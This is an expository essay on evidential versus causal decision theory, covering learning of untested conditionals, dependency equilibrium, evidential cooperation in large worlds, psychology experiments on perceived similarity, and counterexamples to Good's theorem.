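Repeated play doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose two exact copies repeatedly play the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each follows EDT and cares only about the current round. Each begins with a credence of 0.3 that the other will cooperate, whichever act it chooses, so d is 0. As in the personality test example, each starting credence carries as much weight as ten observed cases.

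Cooperating is worth 0.9 and defecting 2.2, so both copies defect. Each has seen the other defect when it defects itself, but has learned nothing about what happens when it cooperates. After 90 rounds, each has a credence of 0.03 that the other cooperates when it defects itself. Defecting is now worth 1.12, and cooperating is still worth 0.9. The value of defecting will keep falling but never drop below 1, so neither copy will ever cooperate. If either had cooperated, the other would have too, and both would have got 3.

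If the copies had begun with credences of 0.5, they would have started cooperating after 31 rounds of mutual defection. By then the value of defecting would have fallen to 1.49, while the value of cooperating would have stayed at 1.5. Each copy would then have received 3 and continued to cooperate.

But even this escape depends on how the copies learn. They assumed that they learned nothing from the rounds in which they defected about what would have happened if they had cooperated. An agent convinced that the two choices were independent would have lowered both credences together after each defection, and defected forever from any starting point. Both ways of learning fit everything the copies observed.

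A similar situation in game theory is called a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens in the game but may be wrong about what would have happened after other moves. Suppose one player can keep $1 or pass it to a second player, who would then receive $4 and return $2. The first player expects to get nothing back, so it always keeps the dollar and never sees anything that contradicts this belief. This is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be best against what the others would really do, because the first player would get more by passing the dollar.

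The second player in this example has a definite disposition to return $2, which a single trial would reveal. The exact copies also have definite dispositions, and they would discover that they match the first time they both cooperated. Two programs that are only similar may have no such disposition for a trial to reveal.

CDT has a related problem that also affects acts the agent does perform. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1, the big box may hold $10, and the predictor is perfect. Let x be the agent's credence that it will take one box. The table compares two hypotheses about how much each act would earn.

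| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents don't depend on the choice | 10x | 10x + 1 |
| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

If the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, x is 0 and both hypotheses predict that it will get $1, which it does. They disagree only about what it would get by taking one box. If x is 0.5, the first hypothesis predicts $5 for one box and $6 for both, while the second predicts $10 and $1. The second will be right whichever act the agent chooses. Traders who believed the second hypothesis would therefore make money from bets on one act's payoff that are called off if the agent chooses the other, and an agent that based its credences on such bets would come to accept that hypothesis.

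CDT relies on predictions about what each act *would* bring, and a bet on such a prediction still stands, but can't be settled, if the agent does something else. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The first hypothesis implies that taking both would have brought $11, and the agent can't check. Demski thinks, but has not proved, that the agent could go on believing the first hypothesis forever. EDT has this problem only with acts that the agent hardly ever performs, but CDT has it in every round, because there is always an act that the agent didn't choose.

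Demski also claims that if an agent's expectations about what an act would bring differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But bets conditional on an act that the agent never performs are never settled, so they can't make it lose money. The argument therefore doesn't show that consistency can correct expectations about such acts when experience can't.

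### Random trials

An obvious remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, as many learning programs do by choosing at random in a small share of cases. Every act would then have a probability above zero, and Alice might discover that Bob responds well to the commitment she had rejected.

A random act may not test the correlation between two deliberate choices. Suppose each of the copies that begin with credences of 0.3 now cooperates in 1% of rounds, picked by its own random number generator. When one cooperates, the other has a 99% chance of defecting. After 10,000 rounds, each copy has cooperated about 100 times, and the other has cooperated in about one of those rounds. Each copy's credence that the other cooperates if it does has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.04. The random trials have made the copies more confident in the belief that kept them defecting, even though their deliberate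 choices always match.

If the copies also share their random numbers, they cooperate in the same rounds. After the first such round, each raises its credence to about 0.36, which makes cooperating worth 1.09. Once defecting is worth less than that, both begin to cooperate deliberately. So random trials reveal the match between the copies only if the copies share the source of randomness.

Newcomb's problem has the same feature. Choosing at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee, is equivalent to the experiment with randomly assigned acts that MacDermott and colleagues describe. It supplies the probabilities that CDT uses, but EDT needs the probability of each outcome when the agent takes one box because it has decided to.

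Random trials can also be dangerous. Demski points out that an agent that is forced to explore will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if there is one. He prefers agents to try an act only when what they might learn outweighs what they expect to lose. For the copies with credences of 0.3, cooperating in the first round lowers the expected payoff by 1.3, but if it leads to lasting cooperation, each copy will gain 2 in every later round. A patient copy might well think this worth trying. Because it would be acting on a decision, its exact copy would make the same trial at the same time, and both would get 3.

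Some beliefs can survive even deliberate experiments. Demski reports a colleague's suggestion that an agent might think the predictor rewards it for taking one box as an experiment, but not for taking one box for its own sake. An agent that believes this will take one box only as an experiment, so its experiments will never prove it wrong. Demski also describes a troll who blows up a bridge whenever someone crosses it as an experiment. An agent that expects to cross safely crosses every time and is unharmed, while one that expects trouble crosses only as an experiment and gets blown up. The two agents end up with opposite beliefs about the bridge, each supported by the agent's own experience.

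Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build testing into their definition of a rational agent. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove correct. This would prevent a trader from blocking an act just by betting that it will turn out badly. If another hypothesis predicts a reward of 3 for cooperating, the agent has to test that prediction by cooperating.

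Whether the agent gets the 3 still depends on the other player. Two exact copies would run the same tests at the same time, so they would find that cooperating brings 3. Two agents that ran their tests at different times could each find that cooperating brings 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can settle on. Folk theorems generally show that many different outcomes can be stable, so requiring tests may not be enough to make similar agents cooperate.

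### Whether tested predictions improve untested ones

The gap between tested and untested credences may be smaller than these examples suggest. While Alice is deciding, she doesn't know which act she will perform, so she uses the same rules of thumb to predict the results of each. When she acts, she finds out how well the rules worked for that act and can revise or drop the ones that did badly. Her next prediction about an act she rejects will then come from better rules.

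If a few simple rules are the most efficient way to predict how programs behave, capable agents should all discover them. They would then agree even about conditionals they had never tested. This is plausible for the simplest correlations. An agent that didn't expect near-copies to behave alike would make many bad predictions about other programs, so it would have good reason to change its mind before it met a near-copy of itself.

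It is less plausible that agents' untested predictions would converge when the programs are complicated. There may be no small set of best rules, and agents may keep finding new ones that improve their tested predictions but change their untested ones in different ways. The number of possible interactions between programs also grows much faster than the number any agent can observe, so a shrinking share of an agent's conditional credences may be closely connected to experience. Agents that often have to work together might develop similar rules, because groups that fail to cooperate do badly. But most of their experience would come from dealing with agents they can affect, and it may not carry over to agents they can't.

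### Settling a disagreement about d

Two agents in contact can try to resolve their differences before they act. Suppose two partners are deciding whether to do a small favour for a distant third party, hoping this is evidence that the third party will help them. One partner has a credence of 0.9 that the third party will help if they do the favour and 0.3 if they don't, so it thinks d is 0.6. The other has credences of 0.5 and 0.45, so it thinks d is 0.05. If doing the favour is a tenth as bad for them as getting the help is good, then according to EDT the first partner should do it and the second should not.

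The partners could average their figures, which would give a d of 0.325 and favour going ahead, but this would give a careless guess as much weight as a well-founded one. It would be better to compare the rules that produced the figures. The third party's program is too complex for the partners to run, so they can't check the rules against it directly. But they can test the rules on other mathematical questions whose answers they can find out, and trust the rules that do best.

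In terms of logical induction, the partners would combine the bets of the most successful traders from both markets. But a trader may have grown rich only by exploiting weak traders in its own market. To avoid this problem, the partners could put all the traders into one market from the start and give them everything either partner has observed. That would take far more computing, so the partners might reasonably choose the first method if each had specialised in a different area of mathematics.

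Both methods assume that rules that do well on questions with known answers will also do well on untested conditionals. If two sets of rules do equally well on every question the partners can check but imply different values of d, the comparison won't show which value is right. The partners also need to avoid learning from the process what the third party will in fact do, because their favour would then no longer be evidence about it.

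Alice and Bob may also be unable to communicate at all. Each could try to work out the result of a merged market and act on it, but only if each expected the other to do the same.

We can only guess how often agents would fail to cooperate for these reasons. One researcher who has pressed the argument about untested conditionals is mildly optimistic. He estimates a 20% chance that superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human's) would fail to coordinate because of this problem. He bases this figure on an intuition that their rules would converge enough. He also assumes that coordination is their only aim and leaves out other obstacles, such as agents rushing to commit before others can.

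## When two agents' credences agree or differ

Two agents that disagree about d can compare their estimates before they act if they can communicate. If they can't, each has to act on the estimate it already has, and the outcome for each depends on both estimates.

### Four pairs of beliefs

In the gift game, each agent can pay $1 to give the other $10, and EDT recommends giving if the agent believes d is above 0.1. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow EDT. Each entry in the table shows Alice's net gain, then Bob's.

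| | Bob believes d is above 0.1 | Bob believes d is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice believes d is above 0.1 | $9, $9 | −$1, $10 |
| Alice believes d is below 0.1 | $10, −$1 | $0, $0 |

These figures are the same whether or not the two choices are in fact correlated. Suppose a false rumour convinces two unrelated programs that the same person wrote them both. Each program's credence that the other will give is 0.9 if it gives and 0.2 if it doesn't. Both give and net $9 each. Since each gave and saw the other give, neither has any reason to doubt the rumour.

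If the rumour reaches only Alice, she makes the same calculation and expects to net $8 (0.9 × 10 − 1). This time she loses $1 and Bob gains $10, because her belief determines only whether she pays, and whether she receives anything depends on Bob's.

The table is a Prisoner's Dilemma with beliefs in place of acts. A causal decision theorist will read it one column at a time. If Bob believes d is high, Alice gets $10 by not believing it and $9 by believing it. If Bob believes d is low, she gets $0 by not believing d is high and loses $1 by believing it. So her belief costs her a dollar either way, and Bob's belief, not hers, accounts for the $10 she receives in the top left corner.

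A defender of EDT can answer that Alice bases her beliefs on evidence, not on what they pay. If her evidence is that she and Bob are alike, Bob probably has similar evidence and has drawn a similar conclusion. The likely outcomes are then the two in which their beliefs agree, and $9 is better than nothing. But the old dispute about acts then arises again about beliefs. The causal theorist can accept that the beliefs are correlated and still deny that Alice's belief earns her anything.

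If Alice knows that Bob follows EDT, she knows he will give only if his estimate of d is above 0.1. Her credence that he gives if she does is therefore her credence that his estimate is above 0.1 if hers is. This makes her estimate of d largely an estimate of how closely his estimates follow hers, and Bob's is largely an estimate of how closely hers follow his. She can't avoid this circularity by learning Bob's estimate, because she would then know what he was going to do, and her own gift would give her no further evidence of it.

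### Dependency equilibrium

The standard way to deal with circles like this in game theory is to look for a set of choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other. The usual version, Nash equilibrium, treats the players' choices as independent, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The economist Robert Aumann proposed a looser concept in 1974, the correlated equilibrium. Someone draws a pair of acts at random, using probabilities both players know, and tells each player only their own act. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by doing something other than the act they were told. This still rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who considers switching to defection assumes that the other's act won't change, and so expects to gain.

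In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn instead has each player compare the expected values of acts conditional on performing them. Let p be a probability distribution over pairs of acts, one by Alice and one by Bob. Under p, the probabilities of Bob's acts may depend on which act Alice performs, and vice versa. Roughly, p is a dependency equilibrium if every act that either player might perform has at least as high a conditional expected value as any of that player's alternatives.

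The rough version fails when p gives an alternative a probability of zero, so Spohn approaches p through distributions that leave every possibility open. In his full definition, p is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on has p as its limit, gives every pair of acts a probability above zero at each step, and satisfies the following for every act *a* with p(*a*) above zero and every alternative *a′*:

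limit of Σ p_r(b given a) × u(a, b) ≥ limit of Σ p_r(b given a′) × u(a′, b).

The sums are over Bob's acts b, u is Alice's payoff, and the limits are as r grows. The matching condition must hold for Bob.

Mutual cooperation meets this definition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let ε be a small number that shrinks towards zero, and consider these probabilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
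| Alice cooperates | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Alice defects | ε² | ε |

As ε shrinks, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1. The probability that Bob cooperates is (1 − ε − 2ε²)/(1 − ε − ε²) if Alice cooperates, which approaches 1, and ε²/(ε + ε²) if she defects, which approaches 0. Alice's expected payoff therefore approaches 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The same holds for Bob, so neither would do better by defecting.

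The result depends on the choice of sequence, just as the result for two copies that were sure to defect depended on whether their mistakes were independent. If each player instead defects independently with probability ε, defecting is worth 5 to Alice in the limit. Spohn's definition requires only that *some* sequence works. Meeting it therefore shows that there are credences on which both players do best to cooperate, but not that two given players have those credences or ought to.

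Many other outcomes meet the definition. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one. Spohn also proves that any pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In his version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. For any x between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x and expects 1 + x. In all of these equilibria, d is 0.5, which makes cooperating and defecting equally good with these payoffs.

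Spohn's definition of equilibrium places few constraints on the agents' credences, as the game of matching pennies shows. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Under this definition, it is an equilibrium for the coins always to match. Bob is then sure that Alice will match whichever side he shows. Strange as this belief is, his choice is optimal given it, because he expects to lose either way.

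The definition requires both players' conditional credences to come from the same distribution p. In the gift game, this rules out an equilibrium in which it is certain that only Alice gives. If p made that outcome certain, she would expect −$1 from giving and at least $0 from keeping her dollar. If p leaves both players' acts uncertain, as in Spohn's equilibria with x strictly between 0 and 1, one player can still cooperate alone, but both players' credences already allowed for that risk.

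### Decisions that influence each other

Spohn worried that his equilibria made no causal sense. If Bob moves second and sees Alice's move, his act can depend on hers. But if each act depends on the other, that looks like a causal loop.

His answer separates acts from the decisions that produce them. He applies it first to Newcomb's problem, where he had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before changing his mind. An agent facing the boxes can think of itself as having decided long ago, early enough for the predictor to notice. That early decision causes both the prediction and the act, so the agent can take one box without believing that it changes the past. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither act influences the other, but the two decisions influence each other as they form, so the acts they produce are correlated.

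One could reply that the prisoners sit in separate cells and can't influence each other's decisions either. Spohn accepts that we may describe their situation that way, and that both should then defect. But he thinks rational players should regard their decisions as entangled even if they can't communicate, because only then can each get the most according to their own conditional credences.

This is the weakest step in Spohn's argument. Both prisoners may benefit from believing that their decisions influence each other, but that is no evidence that they do. His account of Newcomb's problem is better supported, since a predictor may well have observed how the agent tends to decide. Spohn finds the prisoners' case less clear and admits to "a remaining uncertainty".

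Spohn also considers a simpler argument for cooperation, which is that two rational players in the same situation will act alike, so each need only compare both cooperating with both defecting. He agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument skips a step. Two players who both defect also act alike, so the premise doesn't show that a theory of rationality would recommend cooperating. The argument is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

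If Spohn is right, the structure of a game can determine both what rational players do and what they believe, at least when one dependency equilibrium is better for everyone than the rest. Two fully rational players would then never end up in the corners of the table where their beliefs differ. This resembles the game theorist John Harsanyi's view, which Spohn had long opposed, that people with the same information should have the same opinions. Spohn allows that one player may doubt that the other is fully rational, and so have different conditional credences.

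### Cooperation across a large universe

Spohn's account requires the players to have some contact, or at least a shared past. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers agents that have neither. Modern physics suggests that the universe may be large enough to contain many civilizations that can never affect ours. Some of them may reason much as we do but have different values. If we take their values into account when we act, that is evidence that they take ours into account, and everyone may be better off. This idea was first called multiverse-wide superrationality, after Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating with others because they reason as we do, and is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

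No civilization could check whether another had cooperated, so the case for cooperating rests entirely on what each believes about the others. The correlation between any two civilizations' decisions may be slight. As *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* notes, the relationship between two agents' decisions should weaken as the agents become less alike.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, represents these beliefs formally. Each universe is a player, and each player has a type, which consists of its values and its means of promoting its own and others' values. All players start with the same prior probabilities over types, and then each learns its own type and updates. In the main version of the model, if everyone follows a given plan, a player of type t has an expected value of:

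u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ given t) × u(t′, t).

Here n is the number of players, u(t′, t) is how much good a player of type t′ does by the values of type t, and p(t′ given t) is a type t player's credence that any other player has type t′. The sum is over all types.

In one of Treutlein's examples there are two equally common types. A cooperative act is worth 2 to each type. A selfish act is worth 3 to the type that performs it and 0 to the other. Suppose a player believes that everyone will do as it does. With one other player, cooperating is worth 4 and acting selfishly is worth 4.5, so the player is selfish. With ten others, the values are 22 and 18, so it cooperates. By cooperating, the player loses 1 for certain on its own act and gains an expected 0.5 from each other player's act, so cooperating is better only when there are more than two others.

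When there are very many players, a player's loss from its own compromise hardly matters. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the player's type gains more from the other type's compromises than it loses from those of its own other members. Let s be the player's credence that any given other player is of the other type. In the example, cooperation brings a gain of 2 with probability s and a loss of 1 with probability 1 − s, so it is worthwhile if s is above 1/3. It is not worthwhile for a player that is nearly sure everyone shares its values, because that player expects to have almost nobody to trade with.

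Players with the same prior can still have different values of s, because a player's own type is evidence about the others'. Suppose the prior probability that two given players are both type 1 is 1/7, that both are type 2 is 4/7, and that they differ is 2/7. A type 1 player then thinks another player has a 1/2 chance of being type 2, while a type 2 player thinks another player has only a 1/5 chance of being type 1. Neither has made a mistake, but the cooperative plan is good for type 1 players and bad for type 2 players, who would do better if everyone was selfish. The types might agree on terms that favour type 2 more, but the difference in their beliefs narrows the range of terms both would accept.

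Even when both types have the same s, the gains can shrink faster than s does. Treutlein considers players that divide their resources between the two types' values, where the benefit grows with the square root of the amount spent. When s is 1/2, the best even-handed plan is to split everything equally, which makes both types 41% better off than without cooperation. When s is 1/4, each type should spend a tenth of its resources on the other, and the gain is about 5%. When s is 1/10, the gain is 0.6%. A player that thinks the other type is rare spends less on it and expects less in return. The gains fall more slowly if benefits grow with the logarithm of the amount spent, which levels off more sharply than the square root.

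### Whether the others reason the same way

A player may also doubt that the others reason this way at all. In the gift game, if Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob's choice matches hers, and is otherwise sure he will keep his dollar, giving is worth −$0.50 to her, so she won't give.

In a large universe, general doubt of this kind has almost no effect. Treutlein divides the players into cooperators, whose choices are correlated, and others, whose choices are independent of theirs. The others act the same whatever the cooperators do, so they don't affect the comparison. Suppose the two types are equally common and a player thinks that 20% of each type are cooperators. Then s is still 1/2 among the cooperators, and the player should still cooperate.

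The doubt matters if it is greater about one type than the other. If the player thinks that 20% of its own type are cooperators but only 5% of the other type are, its credence that a given cooperator belongs to the other type is 0.05/0.25, or 1/5. This is below 1/3, so the player acts selfishly. A player might well have such credences, since agents with its own values may resemble it in other ways too.

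### How much agreement the model assumes

Treutlein interprets the probabilities in the model as credences rather than as the output of a randomizing device, since separate devices would make the players' choices independent. He extends dependency equilibrium to this setting and proves that if the choices are independent, each type pursues its own values. So in this model, all cooperation comes from correlations in the players' credences.

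He also extends Spohn's result to show that any plan at least as good for every type as the one without cooperation can be an equilibrium. Many plans meet this condition, and civilizations that can't communicate have to settle on the same one. If one civilization expects its partners to split resources equally and another expects them to spend a tenth on others, their sacrifices won't match.

Treutlein suggests that the players might all pick the Nash bargaining solution, which in its basic form maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get with no deal. It is the only solution that satisfies a few plausible principles, so players might arrive at it independently. But they would have to agree on what would happen without a deal, and Treutlein leaves that question open. He also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the Nash solution and cooperating among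 themselves.

The equilibrium concept assumes that all players have the same beliefs about what each type will do. Treutlein calls this too restrictive unless something makes the beliefs agree, such as repeated dealings or players simulating each other. Civilizations that never meet have no repeated dealings, and simulating a distant civilization would be hard without observing it. He is also unsure how far ECL would break down if the players had different priors. His results therefore show what agents with matching beliefs could achieve, but not how often agents would have matching beliefs.

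### A circle of one-sided influence

Cooperation doesn't always require two agents to have the same beliefs about each other. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes agents whose beliefs are one-sided even though none of them has made a mistake.

Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, with Carol on Alice's right and Bob on her left. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, and before choosing, each learns whether that person paid. To get things started, one of them receives a random report instead. Alice probably knows what Carol did, so her own choice tells her little more about it. She has no such information about Bob, so her choice is good evidence about his. In the same way, Bob's choice is good evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is good evidence about Alice's.

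In this example, Bob will see what Alice did before he chooses, so some of her influence on him may be causal rather than evidential. Finnveden treats the example as an exception and otherwise assumes that nobody observes anything connected with the others' choices.

In his next example he stipulates the beliefs. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and can do so for both. Alice believes that d is 0.5 between her choice and Bob's, and 0 between hers and Carol's. Bob believes it is 0.5 between his choice and Carol's, and 0 between his and Alice's. Carol believes it is 0.5 between her choice and Alice's, and 0 between hers and Bob's.

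Alice does better to send money to Carol, who believes she can influence Alice, than to Bob, whom Alice believes she can influence. If Alice sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to the person who believes she can influence him, which is Alice. This raises Alice's credence that she will receive $3 by 0.5, so sending the money is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 to her. If she sends money to Bob instead, that is evidence that Bob will send money to the person he believes he can influence, which is Carol, so Alice pays $1 and gets nothing.

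Bob and Carol reason the same way, so Bob pays Alice and Carol pays Bob. Each of the three pays $1 and receives $3, netting $2. This is more than $0.50 because the $0.50 is only the difference between what Alice expects to net if she pays and what she expects to net if she doesn't. If she thought Bob was 75% likely to pay her if she paid Carol, and 25% likely otherwise, she would expect to net $1.25 by paying and $0.75 by not paying.

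Each agent's result still depends on somebody else's beliefs. With these payoffs, an agent should give only if it believes that d is above 1/3. Suppose Carol thinks that d is only 0.2 for her and Alice, and the others don't know this. Carol keeps her dollar and nets $3, Alice still nets $2, and Bob pays $1 and receives nothing. Bob loses because of what Carol believes about Alice, even though he may have been right that he and Carol are alike in other respects.

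If Bob knew about Carol's belief, he would have no reason to pay Alice, and if Alice knew that, she would have no reason to pay Carol. Finnveden thinks that this kind of cooperation therefore needs either a circle or an infinite line of agents, each believing that it can influence the next. Two agents are enough to make a circle.

The calculation also depends on which acts are assumed to correspond. Alice takes "I pay Carol" to be evidence for "Bob pays Alice" because in both cases the giver pays the person who claims influence over the giver. If Bob were more likely to copy her by paying Carol too, Alice would get nothing. The figure of 0.5 applies only if the agents agree on what counts as doing the same thing, which the number alone doesn't show. Finnveden limits his conclusions to agents whose credences come from thinking they may be running similar algorithms, which gives some reason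 to match acts by their role in the reasoning.

### People who think they are alike

Psychologists have studied whether people cooperate more with those they take to be similar. The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity applies a threshold like EDT's to human players. Call the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. In the theory, a player cooperates if their estimate of the chance that the other will make the same choice is above:

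(T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 5/7. EDT gives the same figure for an agent that is equally confident of a match whichever act it chooses.

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* reports a test in which people briefly encountered a stranger and played one-shot games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, chicken (where the worst outcome comes when both players stand firm) and the battle of the sexes (where both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so). The encounter was enough for people to form an impression of how similar the stranger was to them, and this impression, together with the payoffs, helped explain their choices.

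To study similarity between social groups, Koch, Dorrough and colleagues recruited 583 members of 30 groups in the United States, such as Muslims, Democrats and the upper class. Each participant played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money with one member of each group. Players could choose how much to cooperate, and each knew only one group membership of the other player. People expected more cooperation from groups they saw as closer to their own in socioeconomic success, and they cooperated more with those groups. Perceived similarity in conservative or progressive beliefs had a separate effect in the same direction.

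These findings fit the idea that people treat their own choice as evidence about a similar person's, but they also fit other explanations. People may like those who resemble them, or may want to be fair to someone they expect to be generous. Expecting cooperation isn't by itself a selfish reason to cooperate. In the gift game, an agent that thinks d is 0 does $1 better by keeping its dollar, however likely the other is to give. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could ask each player how likely the other is to cooperate if the player cooperates, and how likely if the player doesn't. If players reason evidentially, the difference between the two answers should be a better predictor of who cooperates than either answer alone.

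## How learning changes the correlation

If Alice learns what Bob did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, her choice stops being evidence about his. If she finds out that he cooperated, her credence that he did is 1 whichever act she chooses, so d is 0, and under EDT she defects. She also defects if she finds out that he defected. But if she doesn't know his move and is 80% confident that they will choose alike, she cooperates, because 80% is above the threshold of 5/7. She cooperates even though she knows that she would defect if she learned his move, whatever it was.

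This conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. According to the principle, someone who would prefer an option if an event happened, and would also prefer it if the event didn't happen, should prefer it even without knowing whether the event happens. But Savage's theory assumes the event is independent of the choice, which isn't true in Alice's case.

### Players who know the other's move

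People often choose as Alice does. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, describes an experiment in which students played a series of one-shot games for money, each against a different person. The same dilemma came up in three versions. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other's move.

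A wish to repay kindness could explain why players cooperated more often when they knew the other player had cooperated (16%) than when they knew the other had defected (3%), but it would put the rate for an unknown move between the two. Players who treated their own choice as evidence about the other's would cooperate most often when the move was unknown. Shafir and Tversky instead think that people facing an unknown move often fail to consider each possibility in turn, and so don't notice that they would defect in both. They also suggest that some people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence the other player's without really believing it. They interpret choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way.

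The three rates fit either explanation, because they don't reveal whether the players' credences about the other player differed between the two acts.

### Good's theorem

If an agent knows that some information would change its choice, it may have to decide whether to get that information. The usual advice is to get free information before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

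Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a $1 bet at even odds on the horse Red Rum. Suppose a bettor can first listen to a tipster, who is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The bettor's credence in a win would be 0.7 after a forecast of a win and 0.2 after a forecast of a loss, so it is now 0.45. Betting now has an expected value of −$0.10, so without the tip the bettor would not bet and would get nothing. With the tip, the bettor would bet only after a forecast of a win, and the expected value would be 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20.

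In general, let e stand for the possible results of looking, S for the states and A for the acts. The theorem is then:

sum over e of [max over A of Σ Cr(S and e) × U(A and S)] ≥ max over A of [sum over e of Σ Cr(S and e) × U(A and S)].

The inner sums run over the states. The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately for each result can always choose the same act for every result.

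The proof assumes that the agent will update correctly on what it sees and then choose the best act. It also uses the same credences on both sides, so the decision to look must not be evidence about the states. When Pruss (2026) extends the theorem, he similarly excludes Newcomb-type cases so that he can use EDT.

### Paying not to look

Skyrms shows how the theorem fails for EDT with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. The predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An EDT agent that saw the contents would take both boxes whether it saw a million or nothing. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the box is empty, so the agent refuses to look.

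Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whatever it does. If it pays, it will take one box, which is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $949,999. If it doesn't pay, it will see the contents and take both boxes, which is worth $51,000. It would therefore pay up to $899,000 not to learn the contents.

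*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies the step in the proof that fails. Suppose the agent expects to take one box without looking, so its credence that the box is full is 0.95. Good's calculation uses the same credence to value looking at 0.95 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = $951,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. But EDT uses the credence conditional on looking, which is only 0.05.

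Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this is the worst case for EDT, because the agent has a sensible reason to pay. It expects its later self to make a choice that it now thinks is bad, and it would save the dollar if it could commit to taking one box whatever it saw. In their own example, the agent doesn't have this reason. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light then flashes red or green in each of two rounds. It is 90% likely to be red after tails and 90% likely to be green after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red as well, and then loses his memory of the round. He is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

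If John doesn't pay, a red light gives him a credence of 0.9 that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the red light he sees may come from the rigging, so his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the money affects neither the coin nor any later choice that matters. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the example depends on a disputed view of how to set credences when one may have lost memories.

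CDT can also recommend refusing free evidence. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) gives a simplified version of an example by Patrick Maher. An agent can bet that a coin in a black box lies heads up, winning 50 cents if it does and losing $1 if it doesn't. Before betting, the agent may look in a white box. A psychologist has predicted whether the agent will look, and turned the coin heads up if he predicted that the agent would.

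Suppose the prediction is 80% reliable, the agent is equally likely to look or not, and the contents of the white box give it no evidence about the coin. Its current credence in heads is 0.5, so the bet is worth −25 cents to it. If it looked, its credence would rise to 0.8 and it would bet, expecting to gain 20 cents. CDT evaluates looking with the current credence of 0.5, by which looking leads to a bad bet, so it recommends against looking. EDT uses 0.8 and recommends looking.

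Maher showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that CDT never recommends against free observations if the agent can control its future choices. Ahmed and Salow propose a related replacement for Good's theorem: a rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The dependence can be trivial, so "take one box whatever is in it" counts. An agent that can settle on such a plan in advance has no reason to avoid looking.

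### Evidence that preserves the correlation

Only some evidence about Bob removes the correlation between his choice and Alice's. Finnveden distinguishes evidence that predictably destroys an agent's perceived influence on another agent from evidence that may raise or lower it but leaves it the same on average.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be running a program like hers or an unrelated one. The similar program will match her choice, and the unrelated one cooperates half the time whatever she does. Her credence that he cooperates is 0.75 if she cooperates and 0.25 if she defects, so the difference d is 0.5. If she learns which program he runs, d becomes 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 0.5. If she learns his move instead, d becomes 0 whichever move it was.

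The two kinds of evidence differ because d is a difference between two credences, one for each of her acts. Let B be the proposition that Bob cooperates, and let e stand for the possible results of an observation. Then:

d = sum over e of [Cr(e given I cooperate) × Cr(B given I cooperate and e) − Cr(e given I defect) × Cr(B given I defect and e)].

If the probability of each result is the same whichever act Alice chooses, this is the average of the values d would have after each result. Bob's program meets that condition, because her choice is not evidence about which program he runs. His move doesn't, because the probability that Bob cooperated is 0.75 if she cooperates and 0.25 if she defects.

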